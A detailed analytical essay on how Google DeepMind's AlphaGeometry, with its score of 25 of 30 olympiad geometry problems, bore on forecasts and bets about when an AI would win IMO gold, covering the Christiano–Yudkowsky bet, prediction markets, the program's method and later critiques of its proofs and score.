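# AlphaGeometry's 2024 geometry result as evidence on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

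## What had people forecast about AI and olympiad gold before AlphaGeometry?

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in plane geometry. According to results published in *Nature* in January 2024, it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, close to the average gold medallist's score on the same problems. This was well short of a gold medal, because the olympiad also covers other subjects. People had been forecasting for years when an AI would win gold, and several had put probabilities on record. An AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, so those forecasts can now be compared with both AlphaGeometry's result and the date of the first gold.

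### The contest and its medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in Romania in 1959. Over a hundred countries send teams of up to six. According to the IMO, contestants get 4.5 hours on each of two days to solve three problems, each worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. They have to write out proofs. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging discrete objects), geometry and number theory (Google DeepMind, 2024). The first problem each day (1 and 4) is usually the easiest, and the last (3 and 6) the hardest.

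The score needed for gold varies from year to year. The jury ranks contestants by total points and gives medals to about half of them, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The gold threshold drops when students find the problems hard, but the same problems may not be hard for an AI. An AI could therefore win gold in a year when the hard problems happened to suit it and fail the next year without having got any worse.

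### The IMO Grand Challenge

In September 2020, Quanta Magazine reported on a project to make olympiad gold an explicit target for AI. Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, a founder of the project, considered olympiad problems about the hardest that clever people can learn to solve with any reliability.

The IMO Grand Challenge has rules designed to prevent arguments about marking. The AI receives each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and must return its proof in Lean. Someone must first translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, which is called formalization. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, must be able to verify each proof within ten minutes. The AI gets the same 4.5 hours as human contestants for each set of three problems and has no internet access. Its makers must release it as open source before the first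 day of the contest.

The rules also give machines no partial credit. If the threshold is 29 points, a machine needs five complete solutions, while a student can reach it with four, worth 28 points, and one point of partial credit on a fifth problem.

Selsam came to treat these rules as flexible. In May 2021, six months before the best-known forecasts, Morrison, Rute and Selsam (2021) discussed the purpose of the challenge on the Lean community's message board. Selsam concluded that it was essentially to ask whether a computer could get gold and what that would take. He also doubted that the open-source rule was feasible. Scott Morrison wanted to start with a lower bar, and would have been "extremely impressed" by a system that convincingly scored one point out of 42.

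### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had been at the IMO in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to discuss the olympiad because of a broader disagreement about how AI would transform the world. Christiano expected fairly smooth and visible growth, while Yudkowsky expected life to look ordinary until something changed abruptly. They wanted a near-term question on which their predictions differed, and had trouble finding one.

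In November 2021, in the comments under a transcript of their debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) settled on theorem proving as a topic where their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky suspected that the field needed one enabling idea, as computer Go had needed search guided by neural networks. He would "not be surprised at all" by a run of startling headlines in 2023 and an AI winning the Grand Challenge in 2024. Christiano gave a win in 2024 about a 1% chance. He thought there could be a lot of easy progress because theorem proving had attracted little investment, but he did not expect enough for a win by then.

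He then raised his estimate to 2%, and later to just under 4% for the end of 2025. After that, he went through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and asked whether a very impressive automated prover could have won gold in each year. Four of the years looked out of reach, four looked tough but possible, and 2011 and 2015 looked possible. He had remembered gold as usually requiring five complete solutions, and was surprised that four would have been enough in four of those ten years. An AI would also get several attempts before the deadline, and one of them might come in an easy year.

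So he moved his forecast for gold to 8%. He kept his forecast at 4% for a harder test, which required an AI built before the contest to solve the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. He counted problem 6 as the hardest by default, but used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

Yudkowsky gave his figure in reply to a commenter, who had mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of the Grand Challenge being met by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky replied that his own estimate was 16% or more, and later said he had doubled a Metaculus number that looked wrong to him. When he noticed the challenge's open-source rule, he set it aside because he saw it as a question of whether people would be willing to publish. He stood by more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

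Neither number came from a model or a trend line. In a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano said he had made his big revision within a week and without seeing any progress in AI. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that his final figure of 8% was probably a bit low because he had wanted to stay consistent.

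### What was at stake

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a prover that had solved many problems from American school contests and two from the IMO. The announcement prompted Christiano to settle the terms of a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The stake was credibility, which he measured in bits, rather than money.

The measure compares the probabilities that the two men had given to what happened. Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI gold at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. Christiano had put the chance of no AI gold at 92% and Yudkowsky at 84%, so that outcome would earn Christiano log₂(92/84), about 0.13 bits. The fraction inside each logarithm is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other. Taking the arithmetic at face value, an observer who had trusted the two equally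 would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky after four years without one.

Each man expected to gain by his own forecast, though the payoffs look lopsided. Christiano put the chance of gold at 8%, which gave him an expected gain of about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%, which gave him about 0.05. Christiano also invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number if he wanted more credit for a win. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.44 if none did. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

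A commenter thought the two-to-one reweighting was far too strong, since neither man had put much work into the question, and proposed factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved his version to a footnote. The commenter seems right, because the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, which is a noisy test of their worldviews.

Christiano also wrote in advance how a gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI's power, might rise from 30% to 50%. He gave bronze or silver about a 20% chance, though he said he had hardly thought about it. Such a medal would not lead him to make either update, he said, and he would give Yudkowsky credit for it only if Yudkowsky had first given probabilities for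 these lower results.

The two forecasts had different terms. Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before an IMO and tested on that IMO, so the last contest that could count was in July 2025. Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025, and had suggested that one way to show it was to test the AI on past problems kept out of its training data. In his 2025 comment, Christiano said he would have gone to about 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 paper at any time up to December, and much higher if it could attempt any past paper at any time. He preferred the stricter reading because it left less room for disputes over whether a system had already seen the problems. He added that if Yudkowsky claimed a win based on an attempt in late 2025, they would have been predicting different events.

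### The other forecasts

Readers of the February 2022 post mostly gave AI a higher chance of winning gold than Christiano did. One estimated 30%, based on intuition. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion. A former IMO silver medallist, who had since served on the jury of a harder contest, gave a greater than 50% chance that machines could solve the easiest sort of combinatorics problem by 2024. This reader thought a purpose-built system might score 35 points on a favourable exam, such as the 2015 one, with little or no general mathematical ability.

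The market on the bet, run on the play-money site Manifold, opened even higher. One early trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, and thought 40% was still too high. The same trader complained that the stake would be tied up for years. This is a reason to discount the early prices, since traders may leave a mistaken price uncorrected if correcting it locks up their funds until 2025.

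Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* opened in March 2021. By that November, forecasters gave a probability of 8% for 2025 and a median date of 2039. Christiano thought a winning AI was unlikely to be open source, and Matthew Barnett, another commenter, guessed that most forecasters had overlooked the open-source condition. If Barnett was right, their 8% was in effect a forecast for any AI winning gold; otherwise, they must have thought the chance of any AI winning gold was higher than 8%.

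The lowest forecast came from the most organised exercise, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Christiano, the sceptic in the bet, thought gold more than three times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' reputation is little reason to prefer their number, because the two groups were almost equally accurate across the 38 tournament questions with known answers.

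| Forecast | Made | What had to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question, as quoted to Yudkowsky and Christiano | November 2021 | An open-source AI wins gold by 2025 | about 8% |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | The capability for gold exists by the end of 2025, open source or not | at least 16%, later 16% flat |
| Christiano | November 2021, restated February 2022 | An AI built before the contest wins gold at an IMO from 2022 to 2025 | 8% |
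| Manifold market | early 2022 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI has succeeded | 58%, then 40% |
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | An AI wins gold by 2025 | 2.3% |
| Tournament experts | June–October 2022 | An AI wins gold by 2025 | 8.6% |

The two 8% figures near the top of the table therefore refer to different events. The forecasts also differ over the form of the proofs. The Grand Challenge required Lean, while Christiano was willing to accept ordinary prose marked to the contestants' standard. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund launched in November 2023 for an AI that reaches gold standard, also uses ordinary language for both problems and solutions, as Renshaw, Topaz and Rute (2023) noted on the Lean message board. Its solutions must be ones that human experts can read and grade by the usual olympiad criteria. A program that worked only in its own formal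 language could therefore meet some of these definitions of gold and fail others.

Every forecasting question required more than strength in one subject. Geometry usually supplies one or two of the six problems, so a perfect geometry program would usually score at most 14 points. Even in the years Christiano examined with the lowest gold cutoffs, gold required four complete solutions, or 28 points.

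## How did AlphaGeometry work, and what did its score of 25 out of 30 measure?

AlphaGeometry has a neural network that suggests auxiliary constructions and a symbolic engine that works out, by fixed rules, what follows from them. An auxiliary construction is a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention but that makes a proof possible. Researchers have been writing programs to prove geometry theorems since the 1950s, and finding these constructions is the longest-standing difficulty. Infinitely many things can be added to a figure, and nearly all of them are useless. Earlier programs chose among them with hand-written rules of thumb.

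### The symbolic engine

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) named the engine DD+AR in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. DD stands for deductive database, a list of geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, then so does this one". One such rule is that if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angle between PA and PB equals the angle between QA and QB. The engine looks for points that fit each rule and adds the conclusions to its set of facts.

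AR (algebraic reasoning) turns facts about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations. Each line has a direction, measured from the horizontal, so an equality between two angles becomes an equation a − b = c − d between four directions. Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear too, because log(AB/CD) = log AB − log CD. The engine solves all the equations by Gaussian elimination, which adds and subtracts equations to isolate the unknowns. For instance, it gets b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d.

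DD and AR pass facts back and forth until neither can derive any more, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on ordinary processors. The engine cannot add a new point to the figure.

### Making the training data

Very few geometry proofs existed in a form a machine could check, so Trinh and colleagues had a program generate theorems. It built nearly a billion random figures, adding one object at a time so that the conditions in each figure could not contradict one another. The engine then deduced everything it could about each figure.

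Any fact the program deduced could serve as the conclusion of a theorem. A procedure called traceback worked backwards through the deductions that led to that fact to find the smallest set of starting conditions the proof needed. Some of those conditions concerned points that the conclusion did not involve. In one example, the conclusion is that line HA is perpendicular to BC, and the proof uses two more points, D and E, that are not needed to draw either line. The program therefore moved D and E from the problem into the proof, which produced a worked example of an auxiliary construction.

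Data generation ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced about 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which about 9 million contained auxiliary constructions. The longest proof had 247 steps. Trinh and colleagues found none of their olympiad test problems in the data.

Applying AlphaGeometry's method to another subject would require a formal language for the subject's objects, a way to sample random problems, an engine that deduces consequences, and a traceback procedure for that engine. Trinh and colleagues noted that formal versions of combinatorics were still at an early stage, and that building a strong engine for any new subject takes deep expertise. Forecasts of olympiad gold therefore depended partly on whether anyone could build these components for the other subjects or do without them.

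### The proof loop

The language model is small by 2024 standards, with 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. Trinh and colleagues trained it on all 100 million proofs, then again on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

The engine runs first on each new problem. If it runs out of deductions before reaching the conclusion, the language model proposes one construction, and the engine tries again on the enlarged figure. This repeats until the engine finds a proof or 16 rounds have passed. The program pursues many attempts in parallel, using a method called beam search. The model makes 32 proposals for each partial attempt, and the program keeps the 512 most promising, a number called the beam size. In the main test, the language model ran on four graphics processors per problem, and the engine ran on 10,000 ordinary processors shared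 across all the problems.

Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* explains the simple example that Trinh and colleagues used. The task is to prove that if a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, its angles at B and C are equal. The engine cannot prove this from the given facts alone, so the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, because AB = AC, BD = DC, and they share the side AD. Their matching angles are therefore equal, including the angles at B and C.

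The example is only an illustration, since the real program seems not to need the midpoint. AlphaGeometry's output for this theorem, reproduced in *LeanGeo* (2025), has one step and no auxiliary construction. The program needed the language model for problems such as Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO. For that problem, the model added three points and the proof took 109 steps, according to *AlphaGeometry*, Trinh and Luong's 2024 announcement on Google DeepMind's website.

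### The score and the human comparison

The test set, IMO-AG-30, consists of 30 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2022. Trinh and colleagues produced these from 27 IMO problems by splitting three of them in two (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024, *Newclid*).

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs in ordinary language | 0 |
| Deductive database (DD) alone | 7 |
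| Wu's method, the previous record | 10 |
| DD+AR | 14 |
| DD+AR with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| DD+AR with human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average IMO gold medallist | 25.9 |

A machine scored one for a complete proof and zero for anything less. Trinh and colleagues divided the contestants' marks on each problem by seven, so someone with four marks counted as having solved 0.57 of a problem. The 25.9 in the last row therefore means that gold medallists earned about 86% of the available marks on these problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) gives averages on the same scale of 22.9 for silver medallists, 19.3 for bronze medallists and 15.2 for all contestants.

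Trinh and colleagues called the comparison with human contestants approximate. It disadvantaged AlphaGeometry because contestants could earn part marks and AlphaGeometry could not. But splitting an olympiad problem into two test problems could help AlphaGeometry. It proved one part of the first problem of 2008 and failed the other, so it scored one out of two on a problem it had not fully solved. The contestants also read their problems in ordinary language and had two others to work on in the same session.

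### What the test left out

People translated all 30 problems by hand into AlphaGeometry's own language, which is much narrower than Lean. The paper on the improved version, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), calls the need for manual translation a major weakness. A translation can also lose part of the problem. The first problem of 2004 requires a proof that a certain point lies between B and C, but AlphaGeometry proved only that it lies on the line through them.

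AlphaGeometry's language could not express some problems, such as geometric inequalities. Trinh and colleagues excluded combinatorial geometry and could express 75% of the remaining IMO geometry problems. Chervonyi and colleagues later counted every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024 and found that the first version's language covered 66% of them. They turned the full collection into 50 test problems, of which AlphaGeometry solved 27, or 54%.

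AlphaGeometry compares much less well with human contestants on the full set of 50 problems, where the average gold medallist scored 40.9 and the average bronze medallist 27.1. It was 0.9 problems behind the average gold medallist on the selected set but almost 14 behind on the full set, where it was level with the average bronze medallist. Most of the gap comes from problems that the program could not attempt. If its language covered about 33 of the 50, it solved roughly four-fifths of those. Its 54% score on the full set is the better figure for predicting the result of a future contest, because contestants cannot exclude problems from their score.

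The language also left AlphaGeometry unable to solve two problems in the test set, according to Sicca and colleagues, who studied the five it failed. Problem 6 from 2008 makes a claim about the point where two particular common tangents of two circles meet. The circles have four common tangents, which cross at six points, and the claim is true of only one of these points. AlphaGeometry's language cannot specify which one, so any proof would apply equally to the five false cases. Problem 3 from 2021 presents a similar difficulty because the language cannot express that a point lies inside a triangle.

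### Were all 25 proofs correct?

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that the ninth step of AlphaGeometry's published proof for the first problem of 2020 is invalid. The step combines an angle measured from line NM with one measured from line NE as if the two lines were the same, but the proof never shows that M, N and E are collinear. Trinh and Luong had written that a computer checked every solution. A numerical check of the diagram would miss this kind of gap if the three points are in fact collinear.

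Without this proof the score is 24, which is closer to the average silver medallist's score than to the average gold medallist's. Duan and colleagues therefore describe AlphaGeometry as silver-level, and so does the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026). One problem out of 30 is a weak basis for changing the medal, but the original description, "close to gold", depended on an equally small margin.

Sicca and colleagues found a different weakness in the proof of the second problem of 2009. One of its auxiliary points is an intersection of two circles that meet twice. The program picked one of the two intersections at random without recording which, and the proof fails for the other. This weakness is less serious because whoever adds a point is free to choose it, and a reader could repair the proof by naming the right intersection.

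AlphaGeometry's deduction engine takes some facts, such as whether the corners of a triangle run clockwise, from a numerical drawing of the figure. In *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's message board, a user objected that this practice has no rigorous basis. Nobody has formally proved that the engine makes only valid deductions, and *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) notes that its proofs therefore often need an expert's review. The coach of the US olympiad team reviewed its solutions to the geometry problems from the 2000 and 2015 olympiads and recommended full marks.

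A more serious criticism in the same thread, repeated in *Euclean* (2026), is that some of the engine's rules are false. Both give the rule about four points on a circle as an example, but it is not an error, because the rule is a standard theorem for the directed angles AlphaGeometry uses. Directed angles are measured in a fixed turning direction and count as equal if they differ by 180°. The rule can fail for ordinary angles, because if P and Q are on opposite sides of AB, the two angles add up to 180° and are usually unequal.

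### How much did the neural network contribute?

The engine alone solved 14 problems, and the language model's constructions added 11. Trinh and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the system, with a fifth of the training data, a beam size of 8 instead of 512, or two rounds of construction instead of 16. Each version solved 21 problems, keeping seven of the 11 extra ones, so most of the gain remained after a large cut in training data or search. In *Euclid-Omni* (2026), researchers trained a model on only 100,000 invented problems, a thousandth of AlphaGeometry's data, and solved 22 of the 30. But they started from a general mathematical language model with 7 billion parameters, so the comparison does not show how much data a small model trained from scratch would need.

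The fairer comparison is with other ways of choosing constructions. With human-designed heuristics, the engine solved 18 problems, seven fewer than AlphaGeometry. On a larger set of 231 problems from textbooks, regional contests and famous theorems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the heuristics 92.2%. Sicca and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the engine accounts for most of AlphaGeometry's performance, and regard the larger set as more representative. But the larger set is also much easier. The heuristics solve 92% of it without a neural network, which leaves the network little room to improve the score, so the 30 olympiad problems are the more useful test here.

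Two later studies narrowed the gap on those 30 problems. The first retested Wu's method, which turns a theorem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points and checks whether the conclusion follows from the conditions. Trinh and colleagues had given an existing implementation up to 48 hours per problem and credited it with solving 10. In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues translated the problems again and reran the method on a laptop. They could not express four of the problems in their software, but the method solved 15 of the other 26, all but one within five seconds.

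Wu's method and DD+AR are good at different problems. Together, they solved 21 of the 30 problems with a limit of five minutes per problem, which cut AlphaGeometry's lead over the best method without a neural network from seven problems to four. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised its score from 25 to 27. One of the two extra problems was Problem 3 from the 2021 Olympiad, which Sicca and colleagues thought AlphaGeometry's system could not solve. Wu's method has a practical drawback for competition, because it confirms that a theorem is true without giving a proof that a person can read.

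In late 2025, the second study, by Duan and colleagues, removed the neural network and added auxiliary points at random. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem on a single 64-core machine, this method solved 25 of the 30 problems. They then built HAGeo, which calculates the figure's coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that falls on an existing circle. It picks among these candidates at random and runs the engine again. HAGeo solved 28 problems, and a former IMO gold medallist checked its proofs by hand.

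The random result is more informative than HAGeo's. Duan and colleagues designed HAGeo when the 30 problems had been public for almost two years, so they may have unintentionally fitted its heuristics to those problems. Random choice leaves much less room for that. If random points do as well as the language model, many of the problems must have had enough workable constructions for a broad search to find one.

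The comparison is imperfect because Duan and colleagues had also rebuilt the engine. Their engine took 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine, so it could try far more constructions in the same time. It could also handle two names for the same point, a common device in hard proofs that the original engine did not allow. Speed probably explains only part of the result, since the 2024 test used 10,000 processors to compensate for a slow engine. The extra reasoning ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. Without added points, the new engine solved only one more problem than the old one (15 versus 14), but the gap could grow when there are more points to reason about. Testing random points with the original engine and hardware would show how much the new engine contributed, but Duan and colleagues did not report such a test. The present evidence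 suggests that the network was a good way to find constructions in January 2024, but probably not the only one that would have worked.

Duan and colleagues also assembled a harder test of 409 olympiad-level problems, with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics app. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them, random points 204 and HAGeo 263, with 2,048 attempts per problem for the last two. To fit AlphaGeometry onto their machine within the time limit, they cut its beam size from 512 to 16 and its rounds from 16 to 8, but doubled the proposals per attempt from 32 to 64. These settings allowed at most one thirty-second as many proposals as in the original test. AlphaGeometry had still solved 21 olympiad problems, down from 25, with a beam size of only 8, so the smaller search may not have lowered its score very much on the easier problems. The effect could be larger on the harder ones. The 409-problem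 test is good evidence that HAGeo solves more problems on one machine, but it doesn't show how many AlphaGeometry would have solved with the search that earned it 25 out of 30.

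## How did forecasters and bettors read the result, and how far should it have moved them?

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry on 17 January 2024, an AI had two more chances to win gold before the deadline in Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, at the olympiads of July 2024 and July 2025. Most people who commented admired the program but disagreed about how much a success in geometry implied for the other subjects.

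### Mathematicians' reactions

Ngô Bảo Châu, who has won both an IMO gold medal and the Fields Medal, thought it made sense for AI researchers to start with geometry. In a comment in Trinh and Luong's announcement, he compared solving geometry problems to playing chess, because there are few sensible moves at each step. He still found it "stunning that they could make it work". The comparison helps explain AlphaGeometry's success, but it is also a reason to expect less success in subjects that have no short list of sensible moves.

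Evan Chen, who had trained olympiad students for years and led the setting of the US team's selection tests, discussed the result as vEnhance in *January newsflash* (2024). Chen liked the proofs because a machine could check them and a student could read them. They used angles and similar triangles instead of pages of coordinate algebra. Chen also warned that the language model did less than readers might expect, contributing only the few construction steps at the start of each proof. Chen saw the combination of a neural network with a deduction engine as the main breakthrough.

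One online commenter attributed about half of AlphaGeometry's improvement over the previous record to parts without a neural network, because its symbolic engine achieved that much with human-designed heuristics in place of the language model. Another commenter replied that symbolic deduction is also AI, just an older kind.

The split makes no difference to a bet on gold, because any kind of program can win. In his 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalled that his main worry had been a fairly traditional theorem prover winning in a year with a low threshold. The split matters more to someone extrapolating from progress in language models, since about half of AlphaGeometry's gain had another cause.

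Heather Macbeth, who had read the paper early, posted a revised score on the Lean community's message board the day the paper came out. Macbeth objected to four of the 25 successes. Two of the translated problems dropped one direction of an "if and only if", a third gave the program the object it was supposed to find, and the fourth was the half-proved problem from 2008. Macbeth also listed five problems that the test left out but AlphaGeometry's language could plausibly have expressed. Macbeth put the result at "more like 21/32", or about two-thirds.

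Macbeth still found this impressive, and expected such a program to solve most of the easy geometry problems, those set as problem 1 or 4. That expectation is more useful to a forecaster than the comparison with gold medallists, because it predicts which points an AI would score at the next contest. Trinh joined the discussion a day later and regretted that the press had focused on comparing the program with humans rather than with other programs. Trinh thought a fair comparison with people would have to follow the AIMO Prize's rules, under which the AI reads the problems in ordinary language.

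### Forecasts and markets

The Base Rate Times, a forecasting news site, charted how predictions moved after the announcement, both for the olympiad and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Commenting on the chart on 18 January, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news and used to enter maths competitions, considered the rise in the olympiad forecasts very reasonable and, if anything, too small. Mowshowitz's reasons were that AI now had two of the six problems "almost ready", and that the result showed people were interested in the olympiad and would attract more people to it. Mowshowitz thought the change in the AGI forecasts was less justified.

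Alexander Kruel argued that the result mattered for AGI because mathematics is the basic skill AI needs to improve itself, and that success with machine-made training data meant there was virtually no upper limit. Mowshowitz answered that the method worked because this kind of geometry, like chess, has a compact set of moves, and that its success did not mean much for other fields.

Mowshowitz had the stronger argument. AlphaGeometry can only process problems written in its own language, so its score is very indirect evidence about general ability. One participant in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a discussion of another public bet, expected people to build extremely good mathematical AIs that were incompetent at most real-world tasks, as game-playing programs are. Christiano had said in 2022 that a bronze or silver medal would not change his forecasts for transformative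 AI, and AlphaGeometry on its own could reach at most bronze.

Scientists quoted in the London Institute's *AI at the Olympiad* were cautious for a different reason. Mikhail Burtsev thought the "steeper challenge" would be to discover new mathematics that answers an open question, and Thomas Fink argued that AI lacked the necessary intuition. Neither objection bears much on olympiad gold, because the contest uses only problems that someone has already solved.

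The play-money market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet seems to have reacted more to later news than to AlphaGeometry. Its page shows a rise of 20 percentage points beside a retracted July 2024 article that reported DeepMind's systems were at silver level, and a rise of 30 points beside DeepMind's own announcement. It shows no such jump for AlphaGeometry. Soon after the silver-medal announcement, a commenter in *AI achieves silver medal standard solving international* gave the market price as 69%. Subtracting the jumps suggests a price of roughly 20% before the July news, or 40% if the two jumps overlapped. Neither figure is higher than the 40% to which an early trader had pushed the price in 2022. AlphaGeometry may have raised the price from a lower level in January, but six months later traders still did not think gold was likely.

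Traders' later remarks are consistent with this. In early 2025, a trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reminded the others that the market had first jumped because of AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for problems outside geometry. Another called the 85% price at the time a "pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago", and a year earlier was about when AlphaGeometry appeared. The person who had bet $500 on gold by 2026 wrote that a win now seemed very likely only after the silver result.

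One forecast from the weeks after AlphaGeometry came from an AI program built by FutureSearch, a company run by former Metaculus staff. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) reported that the program gave a 25% chance that an AI would place in the top three at the olympiad within three years, a window that included the 2026 contest. Its probability for gold should have been higher, because the top three is a much stricter standard. But the forecast deserves little weight, because the program's reasoning could be odd. To estimate Nikki Haley's chance of winning the 2028 presidential election, for example, it started from the share of past elections she had won, most of them in South Carolina.

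### What people already expected of geometry

The 2022 discussion of the bet helps explain the mild reaction. Christiano expected then that someone who tried hard enough could solve most IMO geometry problems "without any kind of AI", including ones that demand insight from a human. His rule for picking the hardest problem on the exam, which excluded problem 6 if it was geometry, reflected the same view.

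The former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest was even more confident, and thought it extremely likely that a program could already solve most IMO geometry and that the main difficulty was turning the text into algebra. The argument rested on "bashing", which means solving a problem by long calculation. Olympiad juries accept problems that can be bashed, as long as the calculation would take a good contestant more than a few hours. A computer can do the same calculation quickly, so it may easily solve problems that juries consider hard enough for students.

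The jury member then credited the machine with 14 points for two geometry problems. For the remaining points, it would need to solve the easiest combinatorics problem and one problem in either algebra or number theory. Someone who reasoned this way would see a strong geometry program as a likely early step and expect the bet to depend on the other subjects.

AlphaGeometry showed that the step was harder than it sounded. Wu's method, an algebraic approach of the kind the jury member had in mind, solved only 15 of the 30 test problems, even in the later rerun. So the prediction that "polynomial system solvers should easily tackle such problems" was too optimistic, at least for the software people had tried. But the general expectation that a determined effort would succeed in geometry proved correct.

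### From geometry points to gold

A geometry program that never failed would solve one or two problems, depending on the year, for 7 points each, while gold usually takes four or five complete solutions. It would still need to solve two problems from other subjects in a year with two geometry problems and a low gold threshold, or four in a year with one geometry problem and a higher threshold.

AlphaGeometry failed on many problems. It solved 27 in Chervonyi and colleagues' full set, which covers 25 contests, or about one problem (7 points) per contest. Gold would require solving three or four more in a contest. Mowshowitz was therefore generous in counting two of the six problems as "almost ready".

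Strict marking could lower AlphaGeometry's score further. Joseph Myers, another participant in the Lean community's discussion, examined the second problem of 2002, which asks for a proof that a point is the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. AlphaGeometry proved only that the point was either this centre or an excentre, the centre of a circle that touches one side and the extensions of the other two. Human contestants who did not rule out an excentre got at most six points, which the Grand Challenge would count as zero because it gives no partial credit.

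Trinh and colleagues pointed out that AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems in 2000 and 2015, when 14 points was enough for a bronze medal. These were only two of the 21 contests in the test set, so they show what AlphaGeometry could do on a favourable paper. Even in those years, it would have needed another 14 points to reach 28.

AlphaGeometry could attempt problems worth only 14 of the 35 points that the jury member had thought possible on the 2015 paper. These were Problems 3 and 4, both geometry, and it later solved them. It could not attempt the three problems worth the other 21 points: an easy combinatorics problem, an equation to solve in whole numbers, and a functional equation, which asks for every function that satisfies a given identity.

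However, geometry could matter more for winning gold than its share of the points implies. Of the problems AlphaGeometry solved, human contestants had scored lowest on problem 6 of 2000, problem 3 of 2015 and problem 6 of 2019. When a hard geometry problem is set as problem 3 or 6, most students lose its seven points and the gold threshold tends to fall, which makes gold easier to reach for an AI that solves it.

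In his 2025 comment, Christiano listed the problems he had thought an AI was more likely to solve: problems 1 and 4, geometry, inequalities in three variables, functional equations, and equations in whole numbers. He estimated that solving these would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. If the years are independent, an AI that already had all of these skills in January 2024 would have had a 19–36% chance of facing an exam in 2024 or 2025 where they were enough for gold. AlphaGeometry had one of them. The range is rough because Christiano made his estimate after the silver result, but it suggests that success in geometry alone could not have justified a very high forecast.

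### How large an update?

How far AlphaGeometry's result should have moved a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if an AI was going to win gold by 2025, divided by its probability if no AI was. Multiplying the forecast's odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Christiano's 8% is odds of 8 to 92, so a ratio of 2 would raise it to 16 to 92, or about 15%.

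The numbers in this table are illustrative, since nobody can measure the ratio directly. They also start from the 2021 and 2022 forecasts without adjusting for what happened between then and AlphaGeometry's result. Two contests without an AI gold were a reason to lower the forecasts, and large improvements in language models were a reason to raise them.

| Likelihood ratio | Christiano's 8% becomes | Yudkowsky's 16% becomes | Earlier probability of a strong geometry program that would justify the ratio |
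|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 9% | about 19% | about 85% |
| 1.5 | about 12% | about 22% | about 70% |
| 2 | about 15% | about 28% | about 55% |

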